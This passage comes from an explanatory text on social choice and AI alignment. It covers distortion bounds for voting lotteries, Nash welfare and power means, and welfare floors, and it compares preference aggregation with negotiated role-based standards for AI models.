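3. Go down one voter's ranking and keep a running total of the lottery's probabilities. The total starts at 1/(2m) or more and ends at 1. Each place on her ballot adds to the expected ratio at most twice the proportion of the new running total that comes from that place. Since the total grows by a factor of at most 2m, these proportions add up to at most 1 + ln 2m.

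In the three-voter example with rankings 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2, the best lottery for proportional fairness picks option 1 with a probability of 58.6% and option 2 with 41.4%, which gives a worst-case score of 1.47. The lottery that minimises utilitarian distortion has almost the same probabilities.

No rule can do better than order log m. Suppose there are 8 voters and 15 options. Each voter has a different first choice, each pair of voters shares a second choice, each group of four shares a third, and all eight share a fourth. The rankings don't show how far down the voters' approval extends. If they approve only of their first choices, the fairest lottery divides its probability among those eight options. If they approve of their top four, the rule should always pick the shared fourth choice. The best compromise gives 40% to the first choices and 20% to each of the other three levels.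 Each voter's chance of getting an option she approves of is then 2.5 times lower than it could have been, whichever of the four levels marks the limit. Every doubling of the number of options adds another level.

| Options | Nash welfare, best lottery loses at most a factor of | Sum of unit-sum utilities, best lottery loses at most a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | between 2 and 8.8 | between 1.9 and 7.7 |
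| 127 | between 3.5 and 13.1 | between 5.6 and 22.5 |
| 1,023 | between 5 and 17.2 | between 16 and 64 |

With many options, the worst-case loss is therefore smaller for Nash welfare than for the sum of utilities. The Nash bound also needs no common scale, whereas the bound for the sum is of order m without one. But the two columns measure different things, so the lower figures don't show that the fair lottery is better for people.

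Requiring honest voting adds more loss under this objective. Ebadian and colleagues show that every strategyproof rule has a worst-case score of at least the order of the square root of m. Rank-only rules do even worse at maximising egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose 100 equal groups have different first choices and share a second choice. Any lottery gives at least one of the first choices a probability of 1% or less. If the group that prefers that option cares only about it, while everyone else splits their points equally between their top two, the worst-off people get at most 0.01. A lottery that gives that option a third of the probability and the shared second choice the rest would give everybody at least a third. The loss grows in proportion to m, and no rule beats picking an option at random by more than a constant factor.

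Nash welfare removes the need to choose a common scale for people's utilities and, when the group can divide something, gives minorities influence in proportion to their numbers. But it still counts the prude's wish to control what others read, and it still treats judgements about what is true as benefits.

### From the average to the worst-off

Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, place these objectives in a single family called power means. For a number p, the welfare of an option x is

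(average of u_i(x)^p over all voters)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is average utility. As p approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the utility of the worst-off voter.

Suppose nine people get a utility of 10 from one text and a tenth person gets 1, while all ten get 8 from another. The averages are 9.1 and 8, so the first text wins at p = 1. The Nash figures are 7.94 and 8, so the second wins narrowly. The worst-off person gets 1 from the first text and 8 from the second. So p expresses how much average benefit a group would give up to spare its worst-off members, and no ballot about the texts themselves reveals the right value of p.

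Armstrong and Mattei study average welfare rather than the worst case. They assume that voters' utilities are independent draws from one distribution that favours no option in advance. Boutilier and colleagues gave a rule for average utility that awards points for each place on a ballot. Armstrong and Mattei's formula extends it to any finite p, provided the electorate is large. For four options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Borda scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 11, 9, 6 and 0 for Nash welfare, so an option loses more points by dropping from third place to last than by dropping from first to third.

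On the seven ballots that separated Plurality, Borda and Copeland, c scores 61 Nash points, b 52, d 36 and a 33. Option a has the lowest worst-case distortion on those ballots, but it comes last under this rule because four of the seven voters rank it last. However, the formula assumes that nobody knows anything in advance about which option is better, and that assumption fails for a clause that threatens a particular minority.

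### Limits before the vote

A group can also rule out some outcomes first and add up utilities only among the rest. *Participatory Funding Coordination* (2021), a study of how to choose projects for joint funding, observes that rules that maximise the sum of utilities, their product or the smallest utility can all fail to give participants minimal guarantees. It therefore defines versions of these rules that maximise welfare only among outcomes with a required property.

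Wojtowicz and colleagues propose welfare floors that do the same for AI models. A designer could require that nobody does worse than under a lottery that follows the choice of a randomly drawn person, or that nobody loses more than a set fraction of the most she could have gained. The researchers admit that whoever sets the floors gains power, but add that ordinary training on raters' choices already weights people implicitly, through who becomes a rater.

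Rankings alone can't enforce such a floor. On the unit-sum scale, only a first-place ranking guarantees that an option has any value to a person, so an option has a guaranteed minimum value for everyone only if everyone ranks it first. A group that has only rankings must therefore define its limits by content, for instance by excluding every text that allows a model to reveal private medical records.

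Such limits also shorten the ballot, which lowers the bound on the loss, but that loss is measured only against the texts still allowed. If a group settles three of ten clauses in advance, the stable lottery rule's bound falls from 64 to about 23. People who reject the limits will think the real loss is larger, while those who chose them will think the excluded welfare should never have counted.

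### Whether alignment should start from preferences

AI alignment researchers disagree about how much of this problem better aggregation can solve. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers who collect human feedback are already making collective decisions, whether or not they notice. They must choose whom to ask, what form the answers take and how to combine conflicting answers. Social choice theory has studied such questions for decades, and the paper recommends using its methods instead of improvising.

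*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may be impossible to weigh on a single scale. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. On this view, a voting rule with lower distortion loses less total utility, but total utility is the wrong goal.

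Wojtowicz and colleagues, who cite Conitzer's paper, add floors to the sum. This partly answers the objection, because raising the total is no longer enough to justify a sacrifice. But their method still represents each person's values as a weighted sum of features, so it can't represent values that a person refuses to trade off against others.

If the parties negotiating standards cannot agree, someone must choose among the proposals, and a vote on them hides how strongly the parties feel, just as a vote on drafts does. Negotiation seems most promising where a role already has widely accepted standards, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality. It is less clear how negotiation would settle what an assistant should tell a teenager about abortion, because the parties disagree about which role the assistant is playing.
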